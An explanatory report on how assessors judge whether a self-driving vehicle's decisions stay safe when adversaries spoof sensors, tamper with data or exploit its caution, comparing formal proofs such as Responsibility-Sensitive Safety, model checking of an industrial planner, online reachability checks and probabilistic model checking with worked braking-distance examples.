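# Judging whether a self-driving vehicle's decisions can be trusted when others try to mislead it

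## How a self-driving vehicle decides, and how others can mislead it

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software, which tracks the surrounding traffic, decides when to go, stop, turn or change lanes, and operates the steering and brakes. Some of these vehicles already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its fleet has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

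No self-driving vehicle drives itself everywhere. Its maker states an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Draft United Nations rules, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises, require this description to cover geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet.

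Some of those road users may want the vehicle to make wrong decisions. An adversary here is anyone who deliberately acts to cause them. Safety assessors, whether they work for the manufacturer, for a regulator or independently, have to judge whether the vehicle's decisions stay sound when adversaries interfere. That depends on how the vehicle makes decisions and where in the process an outsider can interfere.

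### One decision, from sensor to brake

A car approaching a stop sign at 15 m/s (54 km/h) must recognise the sign at least 26.25 m away if its computers need 0.5 s to start braking after recognising it and its brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. The car covers 7.5 m during the half second. Braking to a stop from speed v at a constant deceleration a then takes v²/2a, which is 225/12 = 18.75 m. If the car recognises the sign only at 20 m, it will still be doing about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) when it reaches the sign.

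*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes driving as a loop. The vehicle senses, works out its position, perceives, predicts, plans, checks the plan, selects a command, and operates the steering and brakes. It then observes the result and starts again.

A self-driving vehicle uses several sensors with different strengths. According to Waymo, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) captures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Lidar can detect a stop sign as a plate on a post, but the vehicle needs the camera to read it.

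Localisation determines the car's own position, often to within centimetres, from satellite positioning, motion sensors and a detailed map. Waymo also uses the map as an input alongside the sensors. The map can include a permanent stop sign that no camera has in view yet, but it may lack a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

Perception then turns the raw data into a description of the scene, including signs and the positions and speeds of objects. For example, there may be a stop sign 40 m ahead, a van in the next lane and a pedestrian on the kerb. Prediction estimates where the van and the pedestrian will go. The decision system, which many papers call the planner, uses the description and these estimates to choose a manoeuvre. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides the planner's work into three layers. The first selects the route, the second makes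 the driving decision, such as stopping at a junction, and the third calculates the exact path and speeds needed to carry it out. Control software converts these into brake pressure and steering angle.

Each stage relies on the previous stage's output. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call this a critical trust assumption in *SoK*, a review of attacks on perception, since an error early in the chain passes into every later stage. For example, a decision system that works correctly will still drive past a stop sign if the sign is missing from its scene description.

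Some vehicles don't have stages that an assessor can separate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports, from an interview with a Waymo vice president, that competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one learned model maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Waymo calls this risky, but it has a commercial interest in doing so. Its own system is also largely learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained as a whole, that fuses the sensor data, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. However, this model also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the road layout along the way, which an assessor can inspect. Without that list, it is hard to tell whether a car failed to recognise a sign or recognised it and drove on.

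### Proposing, checking and stopping safely

Driving software is so complex that designers often surround it with simpler parts that limit the damage when it errs. In the Doer/Checker/Fallback pattern, one channel proposes a manoeuvre, a second evaluates the proposal, and a third can bring the car to a safe stop if the second rejects it. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that a working group of companies and universities compared the published designs and judged those with this pattern the most suitable. Waymo's cars have an onboard layer of the same kind, which compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a variant in which the checker is a health monitor that looks for signs that the vehicle is malfunctioning, and a separate safety channel takes over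 when it finds them.

Suppose the first channel proposes to hold 15 m/s when the stop sign is 30 m away. The checker can calculate that the car needs 26.25 m to stop, which leaves 3.75 m, or a quarter of a second at that speed. If the proposal has not changed within that time, the checker must intervene.

At each moment it either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and Salako and Muhammad analyse it in those terms. It can fail by allowing an unsafe manoeuvre or by interrupting a safe one. The second error also causes trouble when it leaves a car stationary on a public road. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* recounts how Waymo's cars blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco, with no adversary involved. The cars stood still for longer than usual to confirm the state of junctions whose signals had gone dark, and their requests for help from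 remote staff had piled up.

A more basic limit is that the checker also depends on a description of the scene. If it shares that description with the channel it supervises, and the stop sign is missing, it will approve the proposal to drive on. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) therefore pairs the monitor for plans with a separate monitor for perception, which looks for dangerously large errors in speed and position. Fraunhofer names sufficient independence between the channels as a key challenge. Independence is the property that matters against an adversary, because a single false signal can make two channels fail together if they share a sensor.

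### Three ways to mislead the vehicle

An adversary can falsify what the sensors receive. This attack, a form of sensor spoofing in the broad sense, makes a sensor or the perception software behind it report something that is not there or miss something that is. Khan and colleagues sort the effects into a few types: a real object disappears from the scene description, a phantom object appears in it, an object receives the wrong label, or an object's reported position drifts from its true one. The car at the junction would not brake if the sign were hidden from it, and would brake hard on an empty road if it detected a phantom pedestrian.

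An adversary can also falsify data inside the vehicle. The sensors may work perfectly while the decision system receives a scene that perception never produced, or the brakes receive a command that the decision system never gave. The adversary needs access to the vehicle's computers or to the software before it reaches the vehicle. Tampering with a perception model's training examples falls between the two kinds of attack. Some researchers have done this so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger on the road. The falsification happens long before the drive, but the trigger arrives through a sensor that is working correctly.

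In the rest of this report, "attacker" means anyone who does either of these things. An exploiting road user takes advantage of knowing how the vehicle will respond to actions that its sensors report accurately. Wan and colleagues cite reports that human drivers had "bullied" self-driving cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers had learned that the cars would wait.

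The same team systematically searched three decision systems from two open-source driving packages, Apollo and Autoware, for this weakness, looking for cases where the car gives up a manoeuvre that normal driving would allow. Of the nine they found, seven led to a permanent stop, one kept the car from reaching its destination, and one caused an emergency stop. In their simulations, objects lying entirely off the road could keep a car stopped at an empty junction. Someone who deliberately leaves such an object there also counts as an exploiting road user, because the sensors detect the object correctly.

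These nine faults were in hand-written decision rules in software from 2022, and they won't necessarily recur in a learned system such as Waymo's. But designers still face the pressure that produced them. One fatal crash can put a company out of business, as Wan and colleagues point out, so designers favour stopping, and other people can exploit that tendency once they know about it.

No vehicle can resist every adversary, so a claim of resistance means little unless it specifies which adversaries it covers. Security engineers specify this in a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, can do and wants. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) gives a threat model for an attack on a stop sign. The adversary knows everything about the sign-recognition model, because anyone can download it, but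 has no access to the car's internals and cannot alter its digital data. He can change the sign's appearance and position, within limits that passers-by would not notice. He wants the car to recognize the sign too late to brake, which in the paper's running example means at a distance of less than 26.25 m. Each alteration he might try is a disturbance, a single action that may change what the vehicle perceives or does.

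### What researchers have attacked so far

Most of the published work concerns false sensor input. An April 2026 review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025, chosen from 124 candidates, and distinguishes 20 attack methods. In 41 of the studies, the attack changes what goes into the sensor. Seven studies examine attacks on the processing that follows, and six examine attacks on the step that combines data from several sensors. Some studies fall into more than one of these categories.

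Most of the studies examine a single sensor, usually a camera or a lidar. The reviewers counted only seven papers on attacks against vehicles that combine sensors, and some of those attacks disturb just one sensor to disrupt the combined system. Little of the research therefore covers vehicles like current robotaxis, which use cameras, lidar and radar together. Many authors recommend combining sensors to fix the weaknesses they find, but Khan and colleagues object that these authors seldom test whether this works.

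To show that it might not, the reviewers tried to create a phantom pedestrian by simulating false data at the same place and time in a camera image and a lidar scan. They inserted the data directly into recorded scenes, so the experiment tests what happens once both sensors have been deceived. They do not claim that anyone could deceive both sensors on a road in all conditions.

The rest of the literature is also short on realism. Only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world tests, and fewer still vary the weather or the light. Most attacks on lidar and radar also assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system. The 20 methods are therefore not 20 proven ways to crash a car, and only tests on cars now on sale can show whether a laboratory result carries over to their sign recognition. The small number of attacks on combined sensors is not reassuring either. Khan and colleagues attribute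 it largely to cost and access, since the experiments need expensive equipment and makers do not publish how their vehicles merge the data.

### Why a deliberate act differs from a chance fault

Perception also fails when nobody is interfering. Glare, a dirty lens or an overhanging branch can hide a stop sign, and assessors have long experience with such failures. Suppose the sign in the example becomes legible at 60 m. The car then has 33.75 m, or 2.25 s, before the last point at which it can brake in time. The camera takes many images in that time, and if glare spoils some of them, others may be clear. But an alteration to the sign itself is present in every image, so it may prevent recognition in all of them.

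An adversary chooses a disturbance because it misleads the car, and can reuse it on every car that runs the same software. Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that an effective disturbance, once found, no longer counts as a rare corner case. Wan and colleagues add that an adversary also picks the place, so a needless stop that might have happened in a quiet street happens on a motorway ramp instead.

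This complicates the use of a standard tool of reliability assessment, the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations a vehicle meets in use. Statistical methods usually require this distribution to be stable. Salako and Muhammad, for instance, treat each decision of the checker as a draw from a stable profile within a narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day, at junctions with signals, at 10 to 15 m/s, with one software version. Rain and traffic change the profile slowly, in ways an assessor can measure. But a person who has discovered what defeats the vehicle can make a one-in-a-million situation common, and assessors have no table showing how often people will choose to do so.

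### Meeting a specification and being fit to rely on

When engineers call a vehicle's decisions correct, they may mean that the vehicle meets its specification. For example, the specification might require the car to stop before any stop sign that its perception system reports at least 26.25 m ahead. A car can always obey this rule and still run every stop sign that an attacker has hidden, because the perception system never reported those signs.

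In that case, the specification is wrong. A better one refers to the sign on the road instead of the sign in the scene description. Molina-Markham and colleagues do this by defining a safety property, a precise statement of what must never or must always happen, over the true states of the environment. Even a specification written this way can easily omit something. For example, a car that never leaves the stop line satisfies any rule against entering the junction in front of others, and impatient drivers exploit this behaviour.

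The car industry's standards reflect part of this distinction. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning components, and ISO 21448 with hazards from functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. A camera system that misreads an altered sign may have no malfunctioning component. Fraunhofer describes a working group whose list of questions still included how this safety work fits together with security against attackers.

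Whether a vehicle is fit to be relied on for a particular use is a further judgement. It depends on whether the specification is right, how often the vehicle fails to meet it, how bad the failures are, and what the alternative would be. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN regulation on automated driving requires a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and requires makers to show that it poses no unreasonable risk.

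Assessors disagree about which evidence best shows whether a self-driving vehicle's decisions can be trusted. Some want a mathematical proof that the decision rules satisfy a formal specification in every case the specification covers. Others build a probabilistic model of the vehicle and its surroundings, then calculate or simulate how often the vehicle will fail. Many regard the road record of miles driven and crashes as the only evidence that does not depend on a model. People with a security background trust a vehicle once skilled attackers have tried hard to defeat it and reported how difficult that was.

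## The case for proving the decision rules safe

A test drive covers only the situations that occur during it. If a car follows another a thousand times without hitting it, an assessor has learned about a thousand combinations of gap, speed and braking. A proof can cover every combination within stated limits, including those nobody thought of trying. That makes a proof attractive when someone wants the vehicle to fail, because they will look for a combination the testers missed.

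Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, made this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They first object that test miles are weak statistical evidence. A vehicle that causes an average of one accident in N hours has at least a 13% chance of driving N hours without causing any, so a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish it from a vehicle that never causes one. They want fatal accidents to be a thousand times rarer than with human drivers, and they estimate that showing this would take thirty billion miles. Any change to the planning software would restart the count. They don't think simulated miles solve the problem either, because a simulator that accurately predicts one version's accident rate may still miss a new version's odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers.

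A proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property that the system must satisfy (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). A verification program then tries to prove that the property holds in every behaviour the two models allow. If it doesn't hold, the program usually produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

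A proof that the decision rules are safe doesn't depend on other drivers' motives. If the environment model lets the car in front brake at up to 8 m/s² at any moment, the proof covers a driver who brakes hoping to be hit as well as one who brakes for a dog, so nobody has to estimate how many drivers try to cause a crash.

### From a traffic rule to a formula

German traffic law requires a driver to keep a distance that is, "generally", large enough to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. A computer cannot check compliance with this rule until someone defines its terms. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) shows how to do this. "Large enough" depends on the stopping distance, which depends on speed, braking and reaction time. "Generally" is harder to define because the law leaves the exceptions open. The solution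 there is to write one formula to certify that a driver has complied and another to certify a violation only where the rule clearly applies, for example when neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed exceeds 10 m/s. Cases that satisfy neither formula remain undecided.

The rule must also hold throughout the drive, and engineers express this in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The distance rule becomes:

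always (if a vehicle is directly ahead, then the gap to it exceeds the safe distance)

According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), traffic rules mostly use "always", whereas descriptions of disturbances, such as another car cutting in, rely on "eventually" and "until".

Suppose the safe distance is 25.7 m and a recording shows gaps of 27, 26 and 25 m at three successive moments. The gap exceeds the safe distance at the first two moments but not the third, so the "always" formula is false for the whole recording. Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous measurements, also gives the size of the margin. The margins are 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7 m, and the formula's value is the smallest of them, −0.7 m. When a run passes, a test engineer can use the smallest margin to see how close it came to failing.

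Distance-keeping is among the easiest rules to formalise. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) surveyed the field and found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. Researchers are still working on the formal languages for writing such rules, as in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026), which concerns a logic for both space and time.

### A following distance with a proof behind it

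The formula above leaves "safe distance" undefined. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if they close in on it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay off the road. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when nobody has given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

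*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each RSS rule as having two parts. The first is a condition that the car can check from present positions and speeds. The second is a "proper response", a way of driving that keeps the car safe if it starts at any moment when the condition holds. When one car follows another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum gap, and the response is to start braking within a stated time and at no less than a stated rate.

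Suppose one car is following another, both at 15 m/s. The rear car may need 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the lead car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the full 0.5 s and then brakes at only 4 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Working | Distance |
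|---|---|---|
| Rear car at its original speed during the response time | 15 × 0.5 | 7.5 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating in that time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car braking to a stop from its new speed of 16 m/s | 16² / (2 × 4) | 32 m |
| Lead car braking to a stop, subtracted | 15² / (2 × 8) | −14.06 m |
| **Minimum gap** | | **25.7 m** |

The minimum gap is vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B, where v and u are the speeds of the rear and lead cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its least braking and B is the lead car's greatest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. A faster computer that cuts the response time to 0.3 s, a value Hasuo gives as an example, reduces the gap to about 20.9 m.

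This calculation compares where the two cars stop, but they could collide before then. The proof rules that out by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the lead car (b is smaller than B). Once the two cars are travelling at the same speed, the lead car loses speed faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and checking those two moments is enough. If the rear car braked harder, the gap could be smallest partway through, and the formula could miss a collision.

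The proof can be extended from one braking episode to a whole drive. The car starts from rest at a safe distance. If the gap later becomes too small, the car makes the proper response until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it doesn't move off until the gap is safe. As long as the lead car stays within its braking limit and doesn't reverse, no collision can happen in any of these intervals, so by induction none happens during the drive. When several cars are nearby, the self-driving car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to sideways movement, junctions and hidden road users.

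*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that cars obeying the car-following rule don't collide along the lane. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof about systems with both continuous motion and discrete choices. The paper also translates the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, which matters because a correct formula gives no protection if a programmer copies it wrongly.

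### Model checking an industrial planner

A real vehicle's decision system contains far more than one formula, and it changes every week. Model checking automates the search for a proof. A program called a model checker takes a description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and checks whether any sequence of steps can reach a forbidden state.

König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied this to a motorway planner that Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. They built tools that automatically translated the planner's C++ code into a model, so the researchers could check each new version. The part they checked was more than 1,000 lines long and decided when to move to a faster lane.

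The researchers connected the planner to a model of a motorway with three straight lanes. Once per simulated second, every other car may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to +6 m/s². It may also signal a lane change, begin it, or abandon it halfway. The model checker considers every choice, including those a hostile driver might make, as long as the planner's car can still avoid a crash by staying in its lane and instantly braking at up to 8 m/s². The researchers excluded behaviour that would make such a crash unavoidable, which they call excessively malicious.

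The main property was that the car never overlaps with a car in front of it. The model checker produced two counterexamples in which the planner violated this property.

In one case, the planner's car was following a car that started to move out of the lane and accelerated away. A second car farther ahead braked hard. The planner kept data on only one car ahead in each lane, so it treated the road as clearing and accelerated into the second car. König and colleagues point out that tracking more cars would not solve the problem in general, because a longer row of cars could move aside and reveal a stationary one.

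In the other counterexample, the planner decides to change lanes, signals, and waits two seconds before moving. During that time, a car two lanes away starts moving into the same lane. The planner tracks only neighbouring lanes, so it continues the lane change and the cars collide. König and colleagues regard the self-driving car as at least partly to blame.

They replayed both sequences with the full driving software in a simulator and confirmed the faults. They accept that ordinary testing could also have found the faults, with considerably more effort. But model checking found both scenarios without anyone having to suggest them.

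However, they did not prove the industrial planner safe. The reported runs on it ended in counterexamples. They fixed the two faults in a simplified planner of about 100 lines, and the model checker then proved that it satisfied the property.

Scale is one obstacle to proving the full planner safe. A bounded search, which examines sequences only up to a certain length, took about 20 minutes with ten other cars, but although it can find violations, it cannot prove there are none. A proof requires an unbounded search, which took one to seven hours with two other cars. With four, the only run that finished took 5.7 days. Some runs continued for weeks without finishing. The highest estimates in the team's discussions were that four or five cars would be enough to represent every relevant situation on such a road.

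The other obstacle is that the model differs from the real vehicle. The motorway model assumes perfect perception and control, and it advances in one-second steps, during which a car at 15 m/s moves 15 m. König and colleagues say it is unclear what a proof about the model would mean for the real system. A counterexample is easier to interpret because engineers can replay it and check whether it is genuine.

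The method also suits planners hand-written as explicit rules. König and colleagues consider it currently infeasible for most neural-network planners, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes formal verification of end-to-end driving systems under realistic disturbances as largely unexplored. This is a serious limitation because companies such as Waymo rely on largely learned systems.

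### Checking each plan on the road

A vehicle that verifies each plan before carrying it out doesn't need a verified planner. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that no one can verify every traffic scenario in advance, even after grouping similar ones. Their safety layer checks only the car's current situation, and it works with both programmed and trained planners.

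The method calculates a reachable set for each nearby road user, meaning all the places it could occupy at each coming moment. For example, if a lead car at 15 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², then after one second it will be between 11 and 16 m ahead of where it is now. The safety layer treats that whole stretch as possibly occupied. It also extends the self-driving car's plan with a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and rejects the plan if the manoeuvre could overlap with any of these places. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes an arrangement in which every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe path.

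Suppose the gap is 20 m and the plan is to hold 15 m/s for 0.5 s. If the car then braked at 6 m/s², it would stop 26.25 m from its present position. The lead car's rear bumper could stop no nearer than 20 + 14.06 = 34.06 m, so the plan passes. If the plan were to hold 15 m/s for 1.5 s, the car would need 41.25 m, and the safety layer would reject it. Checking an actual plan can allow smaller gaps than the RSS formula, which required 25.7 m in the same traffic because it assumes gentler braking and the worst thing the car might do while responding.

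*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and a co-author later listed serious shortcomings in early versions. These versions were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second, they could not guarantee safety over an unlimited time, and many offered no alternative when a plan failed. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for urban traffic that supplies fallback plans. It guarantees what the paper calls "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

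That covers much hostile behaviour, such as a driver who repeatedly brakes sharply to provoke the car. It leaves out drivers who keep a car waiting at a stop sign, since this causes no crash. It also leaves out many unlawful manoeuvres. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that both RSS and Althoff's method exclude behaviour for which the other road user alone would be responsible.

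Researchers have since applied these checks to newer kinds of planner. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to make a large language model's driving decisions safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines both approaches for one component of the open-source Autoware software. The combination makes sense because a proof about a model applies to the car only while the car behaves like the model, which a monitor can check during the drive.

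### When the scene description is false

All of these methods rely on the positions and speeds that perception supplies. Suppose an attacker makes the lead car appear 10 m farther away than it is. The rear car's scene description shows a gap of 25.7 m, but the real gap is 15.7 m. A monitor that uses the same description never detects a violation of the rule. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does no more than the rule requires, the rear car will hit it at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). The rear car could avoid this crash by braking at 8 m/s², but the rule doesn't require it to brake that hard.

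If the attacker hides the lead car altogether, the vehicle has no gap to calculate. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise notes that when an ordinary detection failure makes the vehicle miss the car ahead, RSS cannot guarantee that it will not hit that car from behind.

Defenders of formal proof accept this and reply that perception needs its own guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated perception separately in their original paper. They distinguish a safety-critical miss, where a dangerous situation appears safe, from a safety-critical ghost, where a safe situation appears dangerous and the car may brake hard in front of following traffic. They want such errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. This report later discusses their argument that several independent sensor systems can achieve this, and whether that argument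 applies to attackers.

Their analysis also shows that a perception guarantee must cover the errors that change the car's decisions. Consider a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. A sideways error of 5 m is only about 3% of the distance, but it can make a vehicle in the car's lane appear to be on the roadside. The car could then drive on when it needs to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. An assessor who knows only the average measurement error cannot tell whether the decision rules will receive good enough data.

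The safety layer can also account for measurement error. If perception can overstate the gap by up to 10 m, the car can keep a reported gap of 35.7 m so that the real gap is at least 25.7 m. Pek, Koschi and Althoff account for uncertain measurements in broadly this way. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adds a margin to the RSS distance. The margin grows with speed and with loss of visibility, and is zero when visibility is ideal.

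A car can detect that fog has reduced visibility and drop back. A false signal on a clear day may not reduce measured visibility at all, and the *VLM-CASE* margin would then stay at zero even if the lead car's reported position was 10 m wrong. A fixed error bound is more useful, but somebody has to justify it for an attacker who may be able to shift that position by 15 m as easily as by 10 m. A bound derived from ordinary sensor noise doesn't account for such an attacker, and Althoff and Dolan state their own guarantee only for the uncertainties and behaviours they have modelled.

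Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. Like the stop-sign property of Molina-Markham and colleagues, this property refers to the real road. But the vehicle needs sensors to check it during a drive, and the attacker may have deceived those too. Proving the decision rules and guaranteeing perception are separate tasks, as the defenders say, but against an attacker the proof can be trusted only as far as the perception guarantee it relies on, which is usually statistical.

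### Choosing what to assume

Even with true sensor data, a proof depends on what it assumes about other drivers. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap at 15 m/s rises from 25.7 to 28.5 m. With no limit on its braking, the rear car must treat it as if it were already standing still. The cost is greater at motorway speed, as the same formula shows when the other values stay unchanged:

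| Hardest braking assumed for the lead car | Gap at 15 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 90.4 m |
| No limit | 39.75 m | 135.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the unlimited case because normal traffic could not flow. Large gaps also give other drivers room to merge, and the car has to drop back each time one does. *ScenePilot* (2026), which searches for dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. That suits a guarantee for vehicles in use, but it hides situations that are riskier than RSS allows and still physically survivable. *ScenePilot* therefore uses a version of the distances based on physical limits.

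Lax assumptions exclude things that really happen. If the car keeps a 25.7 m gap based on a lead-car braking limit of 8 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², a car that does only what the rule requires will hit it at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). The proof is still valid because it applies only when the lead car stays within the limit. An adversary who knows the limit and has a car with better brakes can exceed it deliberately. The adversary may then be to blame under RSS, which matters in court but doesn't prevent the crash.

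These choices matter when the car ahead moves aside and reveals another one. RSS lets a vehicle assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that without this assumption, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 m behind, which is farther than motorway drivers usually keep. If the lead car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the following car may hit it without having broken any RSS rule. König and colleagues counted a similar crash as a fault in their planner and concluded that the safety distance must allow for it. Under RSS, the planner would also be at fault if the sensors had detected the farther car and the planner had ignored it, but not if the lead car had hidden it from view, which two drivers working together could arrange.

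Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. Hasuo reports that people working on standards have often advocated RSS, notably in the work that led to IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions in safety models for automated driving. Hostile drivers can still violate the assumptions even if a regulator makes them public and uniform.

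An environment model can also be too broad. Seshia and colleagues warn that one with too many unrealistic behaviours will produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. They suggest that designers choose assumptions the vehicle can monitor while driving. In the braking example, a car that noticed early enough that the lead car was braking at 10 m/s² could avoid the collision by braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, which is well within the ability of normal brakes. It would still have to measure the lead car's braking correctly, so the monitor helps against an aggressive driver but not against an attacker who has falsified that measurement.

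## The case for computing the probability of failure from a model

The statement "the car always stops at stop signs" is false whether the car's camera misses one sign in ten or one in a million, so no verification program can prove it. Perception always errs at some rate, so supporters of probabilistic models think it is more useful to calculate the probability of an unsafe outcome for the whole vehicle, including its perception.

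An assessor can measure how often a camera recognises signs in test images, combine that rate with a model of the car's speed and braking, and calculate the whole car's probability of failure without waiting for it to run a stop sign. A regulator can compare that probability with a limit, and an engineer can change one number at a time in the model to find out whether a better camera or a lower approach speed reduces the risk more. The software can also account for an adversary by calculating the worst result over every decision the adversary could make.

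### Three looks at a stop sign

A car approaching a stop sign at 15 m/s has to recognise it at least 26.25 m away, as before. Suppose the sign becomes legible at 60 m and the perception system reports once every 0.75 s. The car then gets three looks before the last braking point, at 60, 48.75 and 37.5 m. (Real systems report far more often, but three looks keep the arithmetic short.) If each look detects the sign with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the car misses it on all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

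Multiplication is enough for three looks, but for a model with thousands of situations analysts build a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The next state depends only on the present one. The stop-sign chain has five states. In the first three, the car has not yet recognised the sign and is about to take its first, second or third look. In the fourth, it has recognised the sign and will stop. In the fifth, it has entered the junction without stopping.

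Probabilistic model checking is the automatic calculation of the probability that such a model satisfies a stated property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe how PRISM, probably the most widely used tool for it, does this. The user writes the property in temporal logic with a probability attached. "The probability of entering the junction unstopped is below 0.001" becomes:

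P<0.001 [ F unstopped ]

F means "eventually". To check the property, PRISM usually relies on value iteration. It gives the unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then goes through the states repeatedly, replacing each value with the average of the values one step ahead, weighted by their probabilities. In the stop-sign chain, the correct values work their way back from the junction in three rounds:

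| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered unstopped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign recognised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third look to come | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second look to come | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First look to come | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The car starts before its first look, so the answer is 0.001. The property narrowly fails, because it requires a probability below 0.001. If a model contains loops, such as a car repeatedly edging forward and stopping, the values get closer to the answer but may never reach it. Some versions of the method therefore also guarantee how close the result is.

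### Letting the attacker choose

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state somebody picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. A strategy is a rule for picking actions. PRISM can calculate the highest probability of failure that any strategy produces and return that strategy.

If an attacker can blank one look of their choice, perhaps by briefly dazzling the camera, the model must also record whether they have already done so. In each state, PRISM calculates the probability of a miss with and without blanking the look, and keeps the higher value. Blanking one leaves the car only two useful looks, so the probability of a miss rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

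If all three looks were equally good, it wouldn't matter which one the attacker blanked, but cameras usually read a sign better from nearby. Suppose the car detects the sign with probabilities 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on its three looks. It then misses the sign with probability 0.0003 when nobody interferes. Blanking the first look raises this to 0.001, and blanking the third raises it to 0.03. The calculation shows that losing the third look does the most harm, without anyone having to guess what the attacker will do.

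The 0.01 is the probability of a miss when an attacker with this one ability is at the junction, so an assessor can compute it without estimating how often such attacks happen. An assessor would need that estimate to turn the 0.01 into a rate for a whole fleet, and people disagree about whether anyone can make it.

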